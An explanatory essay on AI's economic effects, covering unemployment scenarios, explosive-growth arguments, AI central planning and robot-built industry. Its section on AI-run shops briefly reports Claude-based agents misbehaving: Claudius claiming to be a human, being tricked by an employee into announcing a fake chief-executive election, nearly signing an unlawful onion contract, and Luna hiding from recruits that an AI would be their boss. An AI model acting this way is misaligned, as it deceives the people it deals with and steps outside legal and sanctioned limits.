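Anthropic sells the technology, and it was preparing to sell shares when its institute published the paper. The starting value of *m* comes from Anthropic's own customers, and the economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant. But they published every equation, tested several assumptions that change the conclusions, and thanked outside economists, including Acemoglu, for comments. The figure of 12 percent unemployment is also unlikely to help Anthropic promote its technology. Readers who distrust Anthropic's inputs can replace them, as the calculations at the start of this section do with Acemoglu's rule.

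Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, a Romanian news report, recalls a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Anthropic's paper doesn't endorse that warning. Only its extreme scenario comes close, and it doesn't say how likely that scenario is.

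According to Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would show how fast abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. Some inputs can already be measured, so evidence could rule out a scenario before its effects appear in GDP.

### What 10,980 adults expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult put five questions to 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. One question was when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The other four were about how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

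The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. They thought it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, that half of its work would be automation, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, cognitive employment down 4.2 percent, and unemployment at 4.6 percent.

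The survey's respondents answered questions about AI, and the model calculated those outcomes from their answers. It used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, which pulls the results towards that scenario. Only 3,259 people gave usable answers to all five questions, partly because half of the sample had been asked about 2027. A quarter of the respondents gave answers that implied a GDP gain of 3 percent or less, while another quarter's answers implied 19 percent or more.

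People expected much less of AI when asked about their own work. The median cognitive worker's answers on the list of eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When workers were asked about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 percent of their hours. That would be about 17 percent of all work in the economy, which is below even the modest scenario. Workers know their own jobs best, but they may also prefer not to think of themselves as replaceable.

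### When machines can do every task

Even the extreme scenario leaves people in charge of most work. Much larger forecasts assume that AI and robots eventually do all of it. In the house-building example, making design ten times as productive multiplied output by only 1.8. If robots also made construction ten times as productive, output would rise tenfold.

The ceiling depends on how much work still needs people. With the same elasticity of 0.5, and machines doing everything else without limit or cost, the ceilings are:

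| Share of work that still needs people | Highest output if workers stay in their jobs | Highest output if everyone moves to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 37.6% (America's non-cognitive jobs) | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| None | no ceiling | no ceiling |

AI that did all cognitive work but no physical work could raise output only to a fairly low ceiling. Automating the last few percent of tasks would raise output far more than automating the first half. If 1 percent of tasks could not be automated, they would still limit growth eventually, but only after the economy had changed beyond recognition.

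If production needed no human labor, machines could build more machines and the economy could grow without a larger workforce. In Korinek and colleagues' figures, America's capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital corresponds to about 29 cents of output a year. Suppose machines could produce that much unaided, their owners reinvested half of it, and 5 percent of the machines wore out each year. The stock of machines would then grow by about 9 percent a year and double in about eight years. If each machine produced twice as much, the stock would grow by about 24 percent a year and double in just over three years. America reinvests much less than half of its output today, so automation alone wouldn't guarantee either rate.

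*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of AI and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of cases. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

**Explosive growth** requires one more step, because growth at a steady 24 percent does not accelerate. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the case for it in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined it as world growth of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023).

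According to this argument, twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much. But more workers have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so output should more than double. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. This loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. An AI workforce could restore it, because factories can turn extra output into extra chips and robots.

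Suppose the first doubling of the machine workforce takes three years, and each doubling produces enough ideas to make every machine 10 percent more productive. The second doubling then takes 2.7 years and the third 2.5. Ten doublings take about 20 years, compared with 30 without the productivity gains. AI research has the same kind of feedback, but here it involves the whole economy, including mines and power stations.

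Critics doubt that the effect would be so large. Income per person in America has grown at roughly the same rate for a century, even though electricity and computers automated a great deal of work. Supporters reply that people were always needed for the remaining tasks, so past growth is weak evidence about an economy in which they aren't. This reply is logically sound, but it also means that no past period can confirm the supporters' forecast.

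The question of physical limits is harder to answer. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that, according to Trammell and Korinek, growth could accelerate only until the economy ran short of something like energy or land. It adds that they could not say when, or whether, any of this would happen. Such a limit might stop growth at twice today's output or at a thousand times. Economic models can't be used to determine which, because that depends on what robot-built industry could do.

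Governments could also restrict AI, and customers may insist on a human teacher or judge even when a machine is as good. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded only that it was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, and that high confidence was unwarranted. According to Ruan, Davidson has more recently found that automating AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

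Much of the gap between high and low estimates comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* notes that AI researchers usually expect AGI, while few economists do. Acemoglu's rule and Davidson's argument are compatible, since Acemoglu's rule describes AI that helps with a few percent of tasks and Davidson's argument describes machines that can do everything.

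Wages could rise for years and then collapse, even before full automation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages depend on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Extra machines make the remaining human work more valuable, as cheap design did for builders. But each newly automated task also pushes more people into the work that is left. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four of the paper's scenarios, and in one of them wages rise and then collapse in this way. The outcome depends on how quickly AI improves and how many tasks are too complex for it, so early wage growth would not guarantee that wages keep rising.

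*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers a transformative case in which, without government intervention, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The share going to AI companies for their services also falls towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of other capital. A person's income would then depend on what they owned or what others chose to give them.

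## Could AI plan an economy?

If machines did most of the work, someone or something would still have to decide what they made and who received it. Owners and customers now make those decisions separately, guided by prices. AI 2027 describes special economic zones where an AI makes them as central planner. The planner would have to calculate a plan whose parts fit together, so that steelworks get enough electricity and power stations get enough steel. It would also have to know what every workplace can do and what people want, and people would have to report to it honestly and accept its decisions. Faster computers make the calculation easier, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded or make people report honestly.

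### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and mine, nobody buys or sells steel, concrete or machinery, so these goods have no market prices. A planner might have to choose between building a bridge from 1,000 tonnes of steel and building it from 6,000 tonnes of concrete with twice as many workers. Engineers can confirm that both bridges would stand. But to know which is the better use of resources, the planner has to know what else the steel, concrete and workers could have produced, which market prices roughly summarize.

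The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of steel if it ran short and lowering it if it piled up. He later thought computers would make this process unnecessary. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay defending markets, quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and says he expected a computer to solve the equations in under a second.

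Friedrich Hayek had raised a different objection in 1945. He described the economic problem as one of using "knowledge not given to anyone in its totality" (quoted in Martinelli, 2024, *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*). A farmer knows which corner of a field drains badly, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery. Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, manufacturers use less tin when scarcity raises its price, and they don't need to know whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started buying it (recounted in Acemoglu, 2023).

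The economist Robert Murphy complains in a podcast, *Can AI Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, that even colleagues who agree with both Mises and Hayek sometimes confuse their arguments. Mises's objection would apply even to a planner who knew every technical fact, while Hayek's is that no planner could know them all.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich later found a partial answer to Mises. He showed that a planner who maximises a stated goal, using a known list of production methods, can also calculate how much one more tonne of steel would contribute to that goal. Those values can serve as prices, but someone still has to choose the goal and supply the list.

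### Calculating a plan

The economist Wassily Leontief developed a simple way to calculate how much each industry must produce. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel. Customers want 90 units of steel and 45 of electricity for their own use. The two industries must also supply each other, so:

Steel = 0.2 × electricity + 90

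Electricity = 0.5 × steel + 45

The solution is 110 units of steel and 100 of electricity. Power stations use 20 units of the steel, and steelworks use 55 units of the electricity, which leaves the 90 units of steel and 45 of electricity that customers want.

For any number of industries, the same calculation is:

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

Here *d* lists what customers want, *A* is the table of inputs each industry needs per unit of output, *I* is the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and *x* lists the total output required. In the example, (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ is this table:

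| Total output needed | For each unit of steel customers want | For each unit of electricity customers want |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| Electricity | 0.56 | 1.11 |

Each unit of steel for customers requires 1.11 units in total, because making it uses electricity, and making that electricity uses more steel.

Computers can do this on a much larger scale. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran such a calculation for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, and concludes that the arithmetic is not the main obstacle, at least for fixed production methods and a few thousand sectors. A real economy has millions of products and many ways to make most of them, so a useful plan would take far more computing. It would also need constant revision.

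The result is only as accurate as the numbers in the table, however powerful the computer. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.6 units of electricity to make, but the planner still believes it takes 0.5. The steelworks will use 66 units of electricity to make their 110 units of steel, leaving 34 for customers who were promised 45. An error of one-sixth in one number leaves customers with about a quarter less electricity than they need.

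### Could headquarters learn what a local manager knows?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, for example by learning from sales records, video and recordings of experienced staff. It also lets a headquarters process far more information than any group of managers could.

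Their model has a headquarters and two managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. No contract can specify how carefully a manager should learn the neighbourhood's tastes, so each manager decides how much effort to make. A manager will try harder if the effort brings more bargaining power when everyone divides the proceeds, which depends on who owns the cafés.

The model uses two numbers to compare the options:

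- **λ (lambda)** measures the benefit of coordination. It is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. It is at least 1.
- **α (alpha)** measures local autonomy. It is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could produce alone, compared with working with headquarters and the same café. It lies between 0 and 1.

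In the model, each party's share of the proceeds is the average of what it adds to the business across the six possible orders in which the three parties could join. In two of these orders, a given manager joins last and completes the business. In one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three, the manager joins before headquarters, so the manager can produce something only by owning a café.

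Let *v* be the extra output from a little more effort when the manager and headquarters have one café, and *G* the extra output when all three parties work together. The manager's reward for that effort is:

If headquarters owns both cafés: *G*/3 + λ*v*/6

If each manager owns a café: *G*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2

The *G*/3 is the same in both. Multiplying what remains by 6 and dividing by *v* shows that central ownership gives managers more reason to make an effort if:

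λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more overall whenever this condition holds. Coordination must make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), and more than 2.5 times as valuable if the manager could produce half. Central ownership might still be better below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

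All this assumes that knowledge can be transferred to headquarters. If only the manager can use what the manager knows, a second café is useless to headquarters without the second manager. The coordination benefit then drops out of the comparison, which reduces λ*v*/6 to *v*/6, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument in the model's terms. AI reverses the conclusion only if it can transfer enough of the knowledge to headquarters.

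Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only *K*, and all managers alike, the condition becomes:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if headquarters can handle information from ten of them. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real company, so their model doesn't show how many companies are near the threshold. It predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Even so, a large firm is very different from a planned nation. A café chain values its coffee and rent at market prices, and it loses customers if it plans badly. A single owner of everything would have no market prices or competitors, so Mises's objection would apply again.

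Some industries have already moved in the predicted direction. The four largest companies' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent, and companies that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger. Most of this happened before language models existed. These trends suggest that better information can favour large companies, but mergers and weak competition policy may also have contributed.

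### Would AI spread decisions out instead?

Knowledge could also move in the opposite direction. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that a café chain's headquarters knows a lot that its managers don't, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. With a good AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need a chain. Goldfarb also expects many people to have access to powerful AI, as they did to personal computers and the internet. In a footnote, he says he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

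Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also spread knowledge out from headquarters, but they expect centralisation to prevail where decisions depend heavily on one another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally mean that individuals can compete with corporations. Both could happen at once, as they have on Amazon, where thousands of independent sellers choose their own products but depend on one company's platform.

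The Cosmos Institute raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured", because much of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. In 1979, Sony's market research found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record. The company's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway, and customers discovered that they wanted it. A survey couldn't have recorded that preference beforehand because people didn't have it yet.

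This is a good argument against a planner that only processes existing data, but an AI planner could also experiment. It could sell a new product in ten towns and see what happened. Morita ran a large company and overruled his staff, so the Walkman does not show that decisions within a firm must be spread across many people. But an economy with a single planner would have no rival to try an idea the planner had turned down. In a reply on the Cosmos Institute's site, one reader accepts the case against a totally planned economy but points out that society could still become far more centralised than it is now.

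Another reason to leave decisions with people on the spot is that AI often does badly in rare cases, where it has few examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's advantage in these cases to shrink as models improve.

### Why would anyone tell the planner the truth?

Suppose three hospitals each need 100 doses of a drug, and the planner has 240 to share out in proportion to their requests. If all three are honest, each gets 80. If one asks for 150, it gets about 103, and the honest hospitals get about 69 each and will probably ask for more next time. If everyone asks for 150, each hospital gets 80 again, but the requests now total 450 doses instead of 300, so the planner may build a factory the country doesn't need.

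A hospital that had to pay for each dose would have a reason not to exaggerate how many it needs. But a rich hospital could then outbid a poor one whose patients are sicker, which is one reason governments often ration medicines in an emergency.

Gmeiner complains that well-known proposals for computerised planning contain little about why people would comply. Fernández Salguero did test penalties, in a simulation where 1,500 participants reported their needs either honestly or with exaggerations of 15 to 140 percent. The planner had a separate, imperfect measurement of each need and punished reports that differed from it by more than 24 percent. It caught about 91 percent of the exaggerations, and lying left participants worse off on average.

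The test avoids much of the difficulty by giving the planner an independent measurement of every need, since a planner with that information would hardly have to ask. Fernández Salguero also notes that all the participants lied at once, so the test doesn't show how much one liar would gain among honest people. AI could provide more independent measurements by checking hospital records and deliveries, but a hospital could also use AI to make an inflated request look convincing. It is unclear whether the planner or the hospital would benefit more.

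### A simulation that the planner won

Fernández Salguero's main experiment compared a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received slightly inaccurate information about demand and used Leontief's equation to set output. In the ordinary market, firms responded to prices over ten rounds. The other market, a "meta-market", added steadier prices and more protection against shortages. The simulation scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, pollution and administrative cost.

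| System | Mean loss in ten training economies | Mean loss in five test economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Meta-market | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary market | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The planner won in every economy, however the simulation weighted the eleven losses. But Fernández Salguero says this doesn't establish that planning is superior, and the paper lists several design choices that favoured the planner.

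The program assigned the 140 firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. No firm could enter an empty sector, even if demand there was very high. The planner set an output for every sector. It also had the table of inputs that linked the sectors, while the firms neither used the table nor bought inputs from one another.

The planner had a rule that raised the supply of essential goods towards 94 percent of demand, while the markets had no rationing or public reserves. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent in the ordinary market. That difference reflects the emergency rule more than planning itself, since governments in market economies ration too. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so a planner that seized property or spied on workers would have lost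 no points.

One problem was that the simulation compared the planner's total output with what customers wanted, without subtracting what industries use up. In the steel example, it would have compared 100 units of electricity with customers' demand for 45 and found no shortage, even when only 34 units were left for them.

Another 100 simulated economies produced the same winner, but more runs can't remove a bias that is present in every run. A fairer test would let firms enter empty sectors, make both systems obtain their inputs, and give both the same powers in an emergency. Until someone runs that test, the simulation is mainly useful as a design for others to correct.

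### What have people handed over so far?

Governments tried to plan with computers long before language models. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a Soviet network that, according to the Cosmos Institute, would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The authorities never built it. Chile's socialist government began **Project Cybersyn** in 1971. Factories sent in production figures by telex, a computer checked them for unusual changes, and officials decided how to respond. The system only alerted people to problems, so nobody needed a special power to overrule it.

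A military coup ended Cybersyn in 1973. The system never ran the Chilean economy, so the country's shortages in those years aren't much evidence about what such a system could achieve. FEE, an American free-market foundation, blames the shortages on price controls and state ownership, and says Cybersyn never solved the problems it was meant to address.

**Large retailers** have gone much further. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager’s responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating orders for individual stores. Headquarters staff decided what each store would stock and could change the system's rules. Local managers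 had much less say, but suppliers and customers could take their business elsewhere.

In both companies the software applied plans that people had designed. **AI agents running shops** make more of the decisions themselves. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison in *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and at one point claimed to be a man in a blue blazer.

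Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Weeks with a loss became rare. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more than adding Cash did. Cash cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract for onions until an employee told them that American law prohibits it.

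People kept firm control of that shop. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase. When an employee tricked Claudius into announcing that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, the people running the experiment put Cash back in charge.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day but persuaded one of the employees to come in at the last minute.

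In August Luna, the AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to SFGate's account of a visit, relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

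The founders had said they didn't expect a profit, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, seems to have started better, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But customers may come out of curiosity for a few weeks, so early sales are weak evidence of whether AI can run a café.

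Andon Labs can overrule both agents. It legally employs the San Francisco staff, guarantees their pay and says it will step in when necessary. People also signed the lease, helped with permits and can end the experiment, so the company's description of its shops as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026) is true of daily management at most.

In September 2025, **Albania's prime minister**, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the process by which governments choose suppliers. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times (2025). A presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, and the opposition objected to this, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

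Rama therefore appears to have the final say on paper, and Diella's title of minister is not evidence that an AI is allocating public money. It is less clear how much officials check Diella's work, as The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* noted at the time. Brojka's May 2026 policy paper, *AI in public Procurement*, still describes Diella's procurement role as something the prime minister had announced.

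### Would it be legitimate if it worked?

Suppose an AI planner really did reduce shortages and raise incomes. People could still reasonably object to it.

A planner needs a goal, and data can't determine how much pollution is acceptable in exchange for cheaper electricity, or whether a hospital in a small town matters more than a faster railway. Fernández Salguero's simulation weighted the losses at random, but a real government would have to choose the weights. Parliament could set the priorities and leave the calculation to AI, as many parliaments let a central bank decide how to reach an inflation target. But priorities that sound clear in a law become vague in particular cases, and whoever interpreted them would have much of the power. Fernández Salguero also argues that people's rights may not be something to weigh against other goals at all, in which case a plan that violated them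 would be unacceptable however much it produced.

Consent is easier to obtain in a shop than across a national economy. A customer who dislikes Luna's prices can shop elsewhere, and an employee can resign. Even there, Luna failed to tell its two recruits at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Citizens can't easily leave a planned economy, so they would need other protections, such as reasons for a decision, an appeal to someone who can change it, and a way to remove whoever is responsible.

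The existing system may not be legitimate either. If officials take bribes, a company that loses a contract might have good reason to prefer Diella. But an AI that can't take a bribe can still apply criteria that a corrupt official wrote. Rama's responsibility for Diella gives voters someone to blame, but it also gives him influence over a system whose main appeal is supposed to be its independence from politicians.

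Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that an efficient system could weaken the people meant to control it. Large companies can spend more on lobbying, and if they also run the AI systems people get their news from, they can influence what voters know. People might invest less in education if their judgement no longer earned them anything, which could make them less able to take part in politics.

The Cosmos Institute adds that an entrepreneur who makes a bad bet loses private capital, while a society that dismantles its price system can't easily restore it. This is a strong reason not to hand everything over to AI at once, but a weaker objection to letting AI allocate, for example, hospital supplies for two years while the old purchasing department stays open. The department would have to keep making some decisions itself so that its staff keep the skill to take over again.

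A second AI as supervisor may not be much of a safeguard. Anthropic found that Seymour Cash, the supervisor, had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

The same problem could arise without a parliament voting for a planner if thousands of companies let the same few models make their decisions. The companies would still have separate owners, but they might all make the same mistakes. Hayek's case for markets depends on different people acting on different knowledge. It is unclear how much of that variety would survive, and statistics on company ownership wouldn't show whether it had been lost.

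## Could AI take industry into space, and how soon?

In AI 2027, robot-built industry spreads through the solar system by 2035. For that to happen, AI would first have to do research, including robotics research, better than people. Robots would then have to mine, build and repair well enough to make more robots without human labour. Rockets would have to carry the first machines into space cheaply. Those machines would have to turn material from the Moon, asteroids or planets into more machines, so that industry there could grow without supplies from Earth.

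In November 2026, cheap launch was the closest of these steps to completion. SpaceX's Starship, which the company wants to make fully reusable, had put satellites into a stable orbit on two test flights. AI agents did some of the work of AI research but had not replaced research teams. Factories used millions of robots, but people built, installed and maintained them. Nobody had made industrial equipment in space from material mined there.

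### From human hands to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which they call a rough research note, gives the most detailed account of the second step. They expect physical industry to speed up later and more slowly than AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial speed-up into three stages.

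In the **AI-directed human labour** stage, people still do the physical work, but AI plans it and guides each worker through a phone or other sensors, as in AI 2027's special economic zones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI might bring the others up to their level by managing them equally well. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round to ten.

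All three factors seem high. Korinek and colleagues put 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations, so about three in five cognitive workers would have to change jobs to double the number in other occupations. That number couldn't double in a country where most people already do manual work. If each factor were 1.5, output would rise to about 3.4 times its original level. The gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

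Growth could continue in the stage of **autonomous robot factories**, when robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The network of factories would have to be able to reproduce itself as a whole, but no single robot would have to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that make motors, and a third the steel for both.

The last stage is **nanotechnology**, in which molecule-scale machines build things. Small objects generally take less time to build than large ones, and some bacteria double their numbers in hours. But nobody has worked out how to get from today's engineering to such machines, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

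In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the same research group, argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that software improves only through new ideas, which get harder to find, while robot factories could double their output by building exact copies of themselves.

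### How fast could robots multiply?

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. To estimate how quickly robots could double it themselves, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what it makes:

Doubling time ≈ value of equipment ÷ value added per year

American manufacturing has equipment and buildings worth about 2.1 times the value it adds each year. If it made nothing but more equipment and buildings, it could double in about two years. By one estimate, AI management might make this two to four times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

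That calculation leaves nothing for people to consume. If half of the output went to people and 5 percent of the equipment wore out each year, doubling would take about four years without the gain from AI management, and about 16 months if AI made the equipment three times as productive. Factories also depend on mines, roads and power stations, which need a lot of capital relative to their output.

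Their other method, which they trust less, estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn enough to pay for another one. A simple calculation gives five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, mainly because the robots would eventually need new factories, then shorten it again because AI would replace the people who now design and manage production. In the main text they estimate roughly a year for each early doubling, but in the appendix they conclude that "a few years" is more likely. For comparison, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

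Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold. That takes ten years at one doubling a year and sixty years at the recent rate for robots. Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. Based on the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

The table applies their range to three starting speeds, with the time per doubling falling smoothly.

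| Length of the first doubling | Ten doublings, no improvement | Time per doubling halves after five doublings | Halves after three | Halves after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.4 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 17 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 60 years | 35 years | 26 years | 12 years |

AI 2027's dates require growth close to the top row's, starting before 2030. If the first doubling took three years and the rate of improvement were moderate, robot factories that started in 2030 would grow a thousandfold by about 2043. That growth would also be extraordinary, but governments would have far longer to respond to it.

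Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks. They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Factories have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the total could grow a billionfold, or 30 doublings, before reaching that limit. Extending the learning rates of other industries that far gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the rate. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the whole extrapolation.

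### What could slow it down?

Materials might run short. Davidson and Hadshar reply that no shortage has ever capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But the historical record comes from an economy that took decades to double. If industry doubles every year and a mine takes eight years to open, industry will be 256 times larger when the mine opens than when work on it began. AI might open mines faster, but it would have to speed up every part of the supply chain by a similar amount.

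Energy would be plentiful at first, but continued growth would eventually give industry a reason to leave Earth. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, people produce about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Ten doublings would raise this to about 10 percent. If nuclear fusion generated half as much power as that sunlight, the waste heat would warm Earth by tens of degrees. Far more energy is available in space, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

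Energy could also limit how fast industry grows long before it limits how large industry can get. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so industry that ran on them could not double in much less than a year. A better design might allow faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Damon Binder has worked out a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that it could double in a matter of weeks.

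Davidson and Hadshar accept that a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train, but argue that early growth could come from converting existing factories, with human help. A car plant could switch to making robots much sooner than a company could build a new plant, but each plant can be converted only once.

Robots also lack **dexterity**. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that in unfamiliar settings, general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". But they argue that the hardware can be precise, since a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane, and that robots mostly need better control by AI. That is reasonable for delicate surgical movements, but a robot mechanic would also have to cope with rusted bolts, mud and badly labelled pipes. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that data on physical tasks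 is expensive to collect, whereas office work produces documents as a matter of course.

Regulation could stop the process at any stage, and they say people may choose to stop it. They also expect strong pressure to continue, since cheap physical labour could relieve poverty and rival countries would want the weapons that robots could make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that authoritarian countries' economies might grow faster because their governments could reinvest more output and ignore environmental rules. A ban in most countries would therefore not be enough if one large country refused to join.

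The learning rates are perhaps the weakest part of the estimate, because there is no trustworthy data for robots. Davidson and Hadshar borrow figures from other industries, which vary widely. The cost of some chemicals halved only after production had doubled ten times, while the cost of computer chips halved after just a fifth of a doubling. Solar panels fall within the range of one to five doublings. Their price has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has halved with about every two doublings.

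Even an accurate rate for robots would not be enough. Robots may become much cheaper while the foundations, pipes and power lines around them do not, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that whatever improves most slowly could hold back the rest. The same problem arose in the house-building example, where design became ten times as productive but output less than doubled.

### AI in space today

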